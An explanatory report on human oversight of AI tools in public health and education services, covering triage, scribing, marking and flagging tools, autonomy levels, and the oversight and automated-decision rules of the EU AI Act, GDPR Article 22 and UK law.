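# Human oversight of AI in public health and education services: supporting professional judgement and replacing it

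## What is human oversight, and which AI tools in health and education does it concern?

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop an AI system while it is in use. ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* describes it more briefly as human control and monitoring. Hospitals, clinics, schools and exam bodies now use AI to sort patients, draft records, recommend treatment, mark work and flag students, usually on condition that a qualified person oversees the result. EU law sets that condition for every AI system it classes as high-risk, as the German engineering association VDE explains in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026).

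The condition rests on the idea that the software is for decision support, which gives a professional information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Professional judgement means that a qualified person weighs the facts of a case themselves, can give reasons for their judgement and must answer for it.

Suppose a family doctor sees a patient who has had a cough for two months. Software turns their conversation into a note and drafts a referral to the chest clinic, marked "routine". The doctor reads the draft and signs it unchanged. In a school, a marking tool has proposed 14 out of 20 for an essay. The teacher looks through the essay, finds the mark reasonable and clicks to confirm.

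The signed records look the same whether the professional or the software made the judgement. If the doctor had concluded during the appointment that the cough could wait for a routine slot, the software only typed up her conclusion. But if she gave no thought to urgency until she saw the word on the screen, the software made the judgement and she let it stand. Similarly, the teacher may have read the essay and had a mark in mind before she looked at the proposal, or she may have seen the 14 first and then found nothing to object to.

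Some clinical software shows its output only after the clinician has reviewed the case, and some shows it from the start. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) calls these sequential and concurrent workflows. The difference between deciding and signing also matters in law. EU data-protection guidance, which the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) repeats in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, treats a decision as fully automated when a person routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it.

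### The kinds of tool

In October 2026, the American Medical Association published a non-binding framework for AI that performs clinical functions. It sensibly begins with which function the AI performs. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) lists these functions as documenting, monitoring, triaging, recommending care and diagnosing. Schools and exam bodies also use AI to mark work and flag students.

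Triage tools sort people by urgency or need. They take in symptoms that a patient types, a referral letter, a scan or a set of vital signs, and produce an urgency category, a place in a queue or advice on where to go. Sometimes the output goes straight to the patient. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), in its *Proposed Policy Positions*, counts symptom checkers and triage apps as clinical decision support even though patients may use them directly, so a clinician does not necessarily see the output of a tool classed as decision support.

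Documentation tools turn speech or rough notes into a draft record. The best-known kind in medicine is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and sometimes a referral letter. A similar tool in schools drafts a pupil's report from a teacher's rough notes.

Recommendation tools use a patient's history, test results and medicines to suggest a treatment, dose or further test. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments from patients' records, is often cited as a failure. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that Watson recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in some cases, while its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors.

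Marking tools take a student's work, usually with a mark scheme or some scripts that people have already marked, and propose a mark, often with written comments. Grading systems can produce grades without using the student's work. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on schools' past results, and according to the EDPS about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The algorithm was a statistical formula, not modern AI, but it raised the same oversight problem.

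Flagging tools use attendance, grades, log-ins, assignment text or what a pupil types on a school device. They produce a warning that a student may drop out, have cheated or be in distress.

Whether a person can check an AI tool's output depends largely on the tool's input. A teacher can compare a proposed mark with the essay, and a doctor can compare a draft note with her memory of the appointment, though that memory fades over the day. A dropout warning is harder to check because it predicts something that has not happened yet, so the teacher who receives it can only judge whether it fits what she knows of the student.

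### The forms of oversight

In case-by-case review a person approves each output before it takes effect. The referral and the essay mark both fall under this form.

In live monitoring with power to stop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. This oversight is meaningful only if the person can actually use that power. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the EDPS asks for a formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator who suspects a systemic fault halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

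Under sampled review, outputs take effect at once and a person checks only some of them afterwards. The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate and wants the sample to include both positive and negative outcomes. Both are needed because a school that reviews only the students a tool flagged will not find the ones it missed.

If a reviewer draws 10% of cases at random, a single error has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. If the same fault affects 20 cases, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Sampling is therefore a decent way to discover a recurring fault, but it does little to protect any particular patient or pupil from it. Review can also come too late. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of software that submits requests to American health insurers for approval of treatment. By the time anyone looks at a mistaken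 submission, it is already in another organisation's system, so it is important to monitor the delay between an action and its discovery.

Much of the literature describes humans as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but the meanings of these terms are not fully settled. "In the loop" usually means case-by-case review, though AMIA calls the idea widely endorsed but poorly defined. The meaning of "on the loop" varies more. In AMIA's one-page diagram, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, it means supervising a system that acts independently and intervening if necessary. In *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, it means reading logs after the fact. The EU's expert group on AI used it in 2019 to cover human involvement in the design cycle as well as monitoring, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A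 hospital that promises "human-on-the-loop" oversight could therefore mean that a nurse can stop the system while it is running, or that an auditor will review its logs weeks later.

All of these forms of oversight depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. A doctor shows this bias by signing a wrong dose because the software proposed it, or by overlooking a fracture because the software did not mark it.

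### A scale of autonomy

AI tools vary in how far they act rather than advise, and several groups have tried to divide this range into numbered levels. Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels, A0 to A4, in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR) on 24 November. They wrote the scale for clinical work, and the school examples below extend it by analogy.

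| Level | Example in a kidney clinic | Example in a school |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Displays the trend in a patient's blood results | Shows which questions a class got wrong |
| A1, advisory decision support | Suggests a lower dose of a drug | Suggests a mark for an essay |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares the new prescription, which goes out once the doctor approves it | Enters the mark, which reaches the pupil once the teacher confirms it |
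| A3, bounded delegated action | Orders a repeat blood test by itself, under conditions the clinic set beforehand | Releases quiz marks by itself, within limits the school set beforehand |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Runs tests and doses over months and adapts the plan as results come in | Sets a pupil's work over a term and adapts it to the results |

A level applies to a particular task and action in an organisation's workflow, not to a product. The same kidney software could be at A0 when it displays results and at A3 when it orders blood tests.

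One of the two most important boundaries is the step from A1 to A2, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. Beyond it, the system prepares something that can take effect, such as an order or a message, and a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for that specific case before it is released. A person decides on both sides of this boundary, but a doctor who receives only advice still has to write the prescription, which involves some thought. When the system has already prepared the prescription, the doctor can agree with one click, and disagreeing takes more work.

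The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. From A3 onward, the system acts without anyone authorising each case at the time, although someone may have approved the whole class of cases in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the technology, makes the same distinction between drafting orders for a clinician to approve and placing them autonomously, which it treats as different degrees of agency. It places human oversight where it is most useful, before actions that are serious or hard to reverse.

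Read literally, these definitions are demanding. The doctor's referral is at A2 if it goes out only after she signs it. If the surgery changes the settings so that drafts go out overnight unless she objects, the referral moves to A3, because not objecting is not explicit authorisation. The teacher is at A2 when she confirms the mark for one essay. If she confirms thirty marks at once with a single button, it is hard to see how her approval is still "informed" and "case-specific", even though the software is the same and her name is on every mark.

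The scale is a proposal that nobody has validated. Liu and Liu present it as a viewpoint, and their worked examples show how to classify a system, but not that the classification is reliable or that delegated action is safe. Independent evaluators still need to test whether two people would put the same tool at the same level, how much work the scheme creates and whether it affects care. There are also competing schemes. Festor, Habli and colleagues had earlier mapped levels of autonomy onto clinical decision support. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* numbers its levels from L0 to L5 and places the critical shift to delegated execution at Level 3, but it has not been tested empirically either. The line between advice and delegation seems to match how staff think. In the interview study *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial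 Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses distinguished consulting a tool from delegating work to it, although the interviewers had not introduced the distinction.

Scales of autonomy do not measure how much harm an error could do. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation that helps a trial participant decide whether to consent. An AI tool can produce both at the same level of autonomy, but an error in the explanation does far more damage. A higher level is also not an improvement in itself. Liu and Liu state that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

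### Why public services are different

Competition does little to correct a bad AI tool in public health and education services, because the people it affects often cannot go elsewhere. A customer who distrusts a shop's recommendation software can use another shop, but a patient in a publicly funded health service often has only one local hospital, and pupils sit the exams their school has entered them for. The students whom Ofqual's algorithm marked down could not turn to another regulator. These services must therefore rely more on oversight and appeals.

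Public bodies also generally have to give reasons for decisions that affect people's rights, and provide some way to challenge them. This limits what the overseer may leave to the software, because a doctor or teacher who can only say that the software produced a result gives the patient or pupil no reasoning to dispute. The EDPS asks for explanations that let the person affected understand, review and challenge the decision, and its 2026 checklist adds accessible appeal routes.

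Services usually buy these tools because they are short of staff. AMIA's *Human Judgment in the Age of Clinical AI* cites national clinician shortages and growing documentation time as reasons why American health care has so much to gain from AI. This is a respectable motive, but it conflicts with oversight, because careful review uses up the hours that the tool was supposed to save. Jialin Liu, who co-wrote the JMIR scale, has written elsewhere that a "verification burden" on physicians may draw attention away from their own clinical reasoning. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how far such pressure can weaken review. Between 2016 and 2019, the country's welfare agency matched tax records against benefit claims and issued debt notices. The EDPS recounts that staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded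 volume.

### Three questions that people confuse

People arguing about oversight often treat three questions as one: whether a person is present, whether that person can judge independently, and whether the decision needs a person.

Presence is the easiest to establish, since a signature or log entry proves it, but it is worth the least by itself. A contribution to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, raises the question of whether a human's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. For clinical tools, AMIA says more bluntly that "clinician checks output" is not enough, because a clinician has so little information in any one interaction.

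Independent judgement depends on four conditions, which the EDPS adopts from research by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs a means to intervene, the information to evaluate the output, the authority to depart from it, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's job centres fell short on several of these between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers were formally allowed to override it. But they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Clinicians describe a milder version of the problem. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, and the clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for responding when an AI tool errs or leaves them uncertain. Sixteen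 interviews are too few to show how common this is.

Informed people disagree about whether the decision needs a person at all. AMIA holds that humans with the right expertise should make the final clinical choices. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* argues that AI should act alone on some cases and support clinicians on others. The American Medical Association's position is between these two, since its framework would let AI's clinical authority grow with evidence and demonstrated performance.

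Adding a person to an automated system does not always improve it. The EDPS lists the common view that it can only help as a flawed assumption, because a badly designed pairing can combine human slowness with the machine's inflexibility. A reviewer also cannot make up for a poor tool. The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent intervention to avoid harm, an organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks.

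The questions also require different evidence. A staff rota can show that a teacher was there to confirm the marks. To learn whether she could judge them, someone has to plant wrong marks and see whether she changes them. Finding out whether her review was needed is harder still, because it requires comparing results with and without it. Even if the results were as good without it, the comparison would not settle who gives reasons to a pupil who disputes a grade.

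## What does the EU AI Act require of the people who oversee these tools?

The EU AI Act places its oversight duties on organisations. The provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, must build it so that a person can oversee it. The deployer, such as a hospital or school, must choose people who can oversee it and support them. A doctor or teacher who looks at the output has no separate duty under these rules unless she runs her own practice, which makes her the deployer. Both duties apply only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027.

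### Two routes into the high-risk class

Medical tools are classed as high-risk mainly under Article 6(1), which covers products that already need outside certification. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), the tool must be a medical device or the safety component of one, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation must require a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies products) to assess it. Software that recommends a drug dose will usually meet both conditions. Opinions differ on whether ambient scribes are medical devices, though they seem to be moving towards treating them as such.

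The other route is Article 6(2), under which a system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses. Point 3 of the list names four uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school, university or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can enter
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

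Two other entries matter for health. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge whether someone is eligible for essential public services, including health care, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those services. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritise emergency responders, or triage emergency patients. An emergency triage tool is therefore high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess, and under point 5(d) otherwise.

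Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, in sales material as well as in the manual. A vendor that advertises a tool for setting grades therefore cannot change its intended purpose by writing "for feedback only" in the instructions. A deployer, such as a school, can also change the intended purpose. If a school uses a general-purpose chatbot for one of the listed uses, such as setting final grades, it can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties.

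### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, apply these rules to dozens of hypothetical tools. The guidelines are not binding. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow the guidelines. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of 2026. No final text appears to have been published by early December, so the examples below could still change.

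In the table, "exempt" marks a tool that falls within a listed use but is not classed as high-risk because of Article 6(3). The other tools in the right-hand column fall outside the listed uses.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Evaluates applications; assigns pupils to schools by address, siblings and other details | Answers general questions about entry requirements; translates applicants' documents (exempt) |
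| Marking | Proposes grades for tests that count towards a final result | Corrects pronunciation for practice; averages the grades a teacher has given (exempt) |
| Level | Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Drafts questions for a teacher to use when assessing readiness (exempt) |
| Tests | Watches candidates for signs of cheating | Checks homework for plagiarism |
| Access to care | Shares out limited home-care hours; checks eligibility for screening | Summarises medical reports that a case handler must still review (exempt) |
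| Emergencies | Ranks patients in an emergency department; alerts staff to life-threatening calls in a queue | Transcribes emergency calls; books appointments |

The European Commission separates summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps a student improve along the way. Marking tools fall under the entry on learning outcomes only when they are used for summative assessment. A tool can be used for both. The draft describes a learning assistant that writes feedback reports at the end of each unit, and classes it as high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports when deciding grades. The distinction is clear enough for a final exam, but it is harder to apply in a school where a teacher's view of a pupil builds up over the year from everything she sees, including practice exercises.

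The homework example shows that whether a tool is listed in Annex III does not always depend on the harm it can cause. A student accused of copying an essay may face the same penalty as one accused of cheating in an exam hall, but the plagiarism checker is not covered because the Commission takes "tests" in Annex III to mean supervised sittings.

Point 5(d) is clumsily worded. Read literally, it refers to "dispatching" triage systems, although such systems are not dispatched, and the draft repeats the phrase. The examples make the meaning clearer. Software that transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords is outside the class, but software that uses keywords to help the call-taker judge how severe the case is falls inside it. A vendor could move its software into the class with a single update.

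### Why a human signature does not lower the class

On the draft's reading, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", so a tool can be listed even if, as vendors often stress, a professional always makes the final decision. Oversight is a duty that follows from being high-risk, so a provider cannot use it to avoid that classification. The European Commission accepts that teachers may override a tool that recommends a pupil's level, but still classes the tool as high-risk because a bad one could misplace pupils and harm their later education. It takes the same view of software that picks out applications for health care for an outside body to examine, even though a case handler decides whether to forward each one.

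Article 6(3) does offer an exemption. A provider may take a listed tool out of the class if the tool meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by year group.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the finished assessment without proper human review. An example is a tool that notices a teacher's marks have suddenly dropped.
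- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating files.

All four exemptions assume that the tool does not materially influence the outcome. The draft calls for a narrow reading of them. A tool that scores or ranks material, or labels it "useful", does more than a procedural task, and one that gives a specific recommendation on a case does more than preparatory work.

Human involvement can help to show that a tool does not evaluate people, although it cannot exempt a tool that does. One of the draft's exempt tools listens to an interview between a case handler and someone applying for public services, then writes a summary. The exemption holds only in so far as the handler was present and can check the summary.

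The exemption never applies when a system performs profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age alone is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no conclusion about them. The rule fits the exemption's purpose, which is to cover clerical work, since evaluating a pupil is more than a clerical task. It has a large effect in education because most tools that produce information about individual pupils evaluate their performance.

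Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning and register the tool in an EU database, where a school can look it up before buying. Market surveillance authorities can check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a tool to get around the rules.

One of the draft's examples fits badly with all this. In it, an invigilator suspects a student of cheating during an online test and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system compares the student's typing and mouse movements with known patterns of cheating and writes a report. The European Commission exempts the system as an improvement to a finished human activity. But a suspicion is not a finished activity, a tool that can "deny" the suspicion may reverse it, and analysing how a student behaves looks very much like profiling. Providers would be unwise to rely on this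 example before the final text appears.

### Two tools for one school report

Suppose a teacher has finished a pupil's report, including her view of how the pupil is doing in mathematics. One tool corrects the report's grammar, and another uses the pupil's test results and classwork to propose moving the pupil to the advanced group.

The grammar tool may fall outside Annex III, because correcting a sentence does not evaluate anyone. If a regulator did connect it to the evaluation of learning outcomes, the exemption for improving finished work should cover it, because the teacher has already completed her assessment and the tool corrects the wording without changing the assessment. The draft exempts a similar tool that checks a finished exam paper for grammar and ambiguous wording.

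The exemption applies only if the tool doesn't change the meaning of the text. Changing "can sometimes add fractions" to "can add fractions" makes the sentence read better, but it also changes the pupil's assessment. A provider that wants the exemption has to prevent such edits.

The second tool is high-risk under the entry on levels of education, and no part of the exemption applies. The tool recommends an outcome for a particular pupil, so it does more than prepare for a decision. It does this before the teacher has decided, so there is no finished work to improve. It also evaluates the pupil's performance, which is profiling and would rule out the exemption anyway. The tool is still high-risk even though the teacher must click to confirm the move.

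A vendor might sell both functions in one product. The draft treats connected components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. The grammar function keeps its exemption only if it is separable and does not feed into the proposed level.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 lists five things that the provider of a high-risk system must enable the overseer to do, each "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

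The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly. A teacher using the tool that proposes a pupil's level might need to know, for example, that the provider tested it on few children who were still learning the school's language.

The overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions this particularly for systems that give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker, as most of the tools in hospitals and schools do. This is the vaguest of the five requirements. A provider may try to meet it with an on-screen warning, and the article does not require proof that the warning changes what anyone does.

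The person overseeing the tool must be able to interpret its output correctly. If the tool displays "70%" beside the advanced group, she needs to know whether this is the pupil's chance of coping there or the pupil's rank among other pupils.

The person overseeing the system must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Being able to reverse the output matters when a tool acts before a person has reviewed it. For example, if a system has already moved a patient down the queue, the nurse needs a way to move him back.

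Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. In an emergency department, that means at least that staff still have a usable list of waiting patients when the ranking is switched off.

These requirements concern what the overseer is able to do, and none of them obliges her to approve each output before it takes effect. Article 14 does require case-by-case review for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It sets no such rule for triage or marking, so sampled review or live monitoring may be enough if it suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

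It is still unclear how much oversight is enough. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. The others were still in development.

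### What the hospital or school must provide

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority means more than being technically able to override the software. A new teacher who can change a pupil's group has little authority if her head of department expects her to follow the software. The advisers in Poland's job centres, whose managers sometimes forbade overrides, would have lacked the authority that Article 26 requires.

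The article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Any limit on workload therefore has to be inferred from the word "support". A hospital that gives a nurse thirty seconds per triage recommendation would have trouble arguing that it supports her, but no regulator has had to decide this yet.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers who use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are using it.

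Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most Annex III systems. They must set out whom the system will affect, how it could harm those people, how human oversight will work, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or rights. Data-protection law has its own test for decisions that a machine in effect makes, whatever the system's risk class.

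Articles 27 and 86 apply to systems listed in Annex III, but not to those classified as high-risk through the product route. A pupil whom a tool placed in the lower group could therefore demand an explanation under Article 86, while a patient whose treatment followed the recommendation of a certified medical device would have to rely on other law.

### A use that oversight cannot rescue

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. A school cannot make such a system lawful by having a teacher review its output. Fines for breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

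The ban on emotion recognition makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. A system allowed under this exception can still be high-risk, because Annex III lists emotion recognition separately. The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, which the European Commission says includes facial expressions, posture and the way someone types, but not the content of the text. The ban therefore covers software that analyses pupils' faces for boredom, but probably not software that scans their messages for signs of distress.

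### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly beforehand. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another delay, because the legislators chose fixed dates that do not depend on the missing standards.

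A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change, and the original Act gave them until 2 August 2030. A state school could therefore use an older marking tool that does not meet the Act's requirements for more than two years after new tools have to meet them.

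The Omnibus also softened a training duty that is already in force. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that they must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level. Until December 2027, this is the Act's only general duty to train the people who use these tools.

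### Will medical devices stay in the Act?

Medical devices may leave the Act's main regime before it applies to them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them from Section A of Annex I to Section B, as part of a wider reform of device law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, so Articles 14 and 26 would not cover medical devices, and any oversight rules would have to come from device law.

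Manufacturers have pressed for their products to be taken out of the AI Act because they fear over-regulation from two sets of rules for one product. The health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, made a similar case at an industry conference in October. Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate* reports him saying that unpredictable certification and rising costs delay innovation, and that bringing the AI rules into device law would make the law clearer and more coherent.

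The objection from the patient's side is that device law mainly governs the product and its manufacturer. Article 26 covers how the device is used on the ward, where a sound device can still do harm if nobody has the training or authority to question it. In September, the TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) also warned against an exit. The TÜV-Verband represents German testing organisations, which have a commercial interest in certification.

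The Omnibus left devices in Section A but created a narrower way to cut duplication. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, so that overlapping duties can be reduced. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it could limit the provider's duties under Article 14. It does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to appoint competent overseers. Moving devices to Section B would remove that duty too.

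On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee supports removing duplicate requirements and wants the Commission to propose AI rules tailored to devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices, which would partly fill the gap Article 26 would leave. The committee's wording is compatible with both a full move to Section B and a lighter regime inside Section A. Until Parliament and the national governments agree on a law, the date for medical devices remains 2 August 2028.

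## When is a decision treated as the machine's although a person signed it?

Even when a person has signed a decision, data-protection law treats it as the machine's if nobody with the power to change it really considered the case. In the EU, this rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data. The rule already applies to hospitals and schools.

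### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the right applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The court also read the right as a prohibition in principle, so a hospital that makes such a decision about a patient breaks the law even if the patient has not objected.

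An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards, and the CJEU says these include the same three rights.

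A state school seldom has a contract with its pupils, so it would usually need a law or consent, and consent means little if refusing it leaves a pupil without a place. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

Even under one of the exceptions, an automated decision may use health data only if the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases. Hospitals normally justify handling health data on the ground that care requires it, but that is not enough for an automated decision. A hospital that let software alone rank patients by their symptoms would therefore need each patient's explicit consent or a specific law.

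### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies credit scores. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had passed on unfavourable information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions, in which case Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA.

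The CJEU disagreed. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played "a determining role" and producing it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise the law would have left a gap, because SCHUFA, which had the information about how the score was produced, would have had no duty to disclose it, and the bank, which might have had that duty, generally lacked the information.

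MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that whether a company's score counts as a decision depends mainly on how lenders behave and how much weight they give the score. The same company could therefore be making decisions when it sends scores to one bank and only supplying information when it sends them to another. The ruling did not depend on whether someone at the bank signed the refusal.

Suppose a regional telephone service scores callers' symptoms and sends the scores to family doctors' surgeries, which use them to book appointments. This is close to the SCHUFA case. If a low score nearly always means a three-week wait, the service has arguably decided how long the caller waits, even though a receptionist books the appointment.

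A hospital that runs a triage tool on its own patients is a harder case, because the CJEU's argument about a gap concerned situations with three parties, and here there are only two. This difference helps the hospital little, because it is responsible for the whole process and so still has to show that its nurse made the decision. It can more plausibly argue that the score had no significant effect, at least if it changed the wait by only ten minutes.

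How far a dropout score determines the outcome depends largely on what the school does with it. If a teacher sees the score and talks with the student, the score determines very little. If a college gives a free tutor to everyone above a cut-off, the score determines who gets one, and it may harm the students it did not flag. The closest match to SCHUFA in education is probably a machine-marked entrance test, where an exam body produces the score and universities reject everyone below a certain number. These are all analogies, since SCHUFA was a ruling about credit.

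### The right to an explanation

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 on what people can find out about an automated decision. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

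The court held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

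For a patient, such an explanation might be that the tool would have rated her as urgent if she had reported chest pain at rest. She could then reply that she did report it. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

The ruling covers only decisions that fall under Article 22. A hospital that can show a nurse made the decision therefore does not have to explain it under the ruling, though the AI Act will add a separate right to an explanation for some systems. Because this limit on the ruling gives organisations a reason to say that a person was involved, regulators have grounds to check whether that is true.

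### What counts as meaningful involvement

The EU's data-protection authorities set out tests for whether a human review counts in their 2017 guidelines, which the CJEU cited in C-203/22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and the review must be more than a token gesture. A nurse who sees only the score has not considered all the relevant data, even if she is free to override it, and a trainee who reads the whole file but has to follow the score lacks the authority to change the decision.

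The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that reviewers should have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. They must act before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while they can still change it, and the organisation should record what they did. Designing the system does not count as involvement in its decisions, and someone who only enters the data does not make the decision.

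The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and says that spot checks are not sufficient. A school that releases final marks at once and later checks one in ten might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but under the ICO's test all of the marks would count as automated, because even the checked ones took effect before anyone looked at them. The ICO lists awarding grades among the decisions that may be significant enough for the rules to apply.

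In one of the ICO's examples of a decision that counts as a person's, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The system supplied facts, and the manager judged what they meant. A score is harder to review because it already contains a judgement about the person, and the ICO warns that reviewers often struggle to explain or challenge the result of profiling. In its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO also notes evidence that organisations apply "meaningful involvement" inconsistently.

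### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, are not retroactive.

A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to a vote in Parliament, that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. For example, they could decide whether a quick sign-off on exam marks counts.

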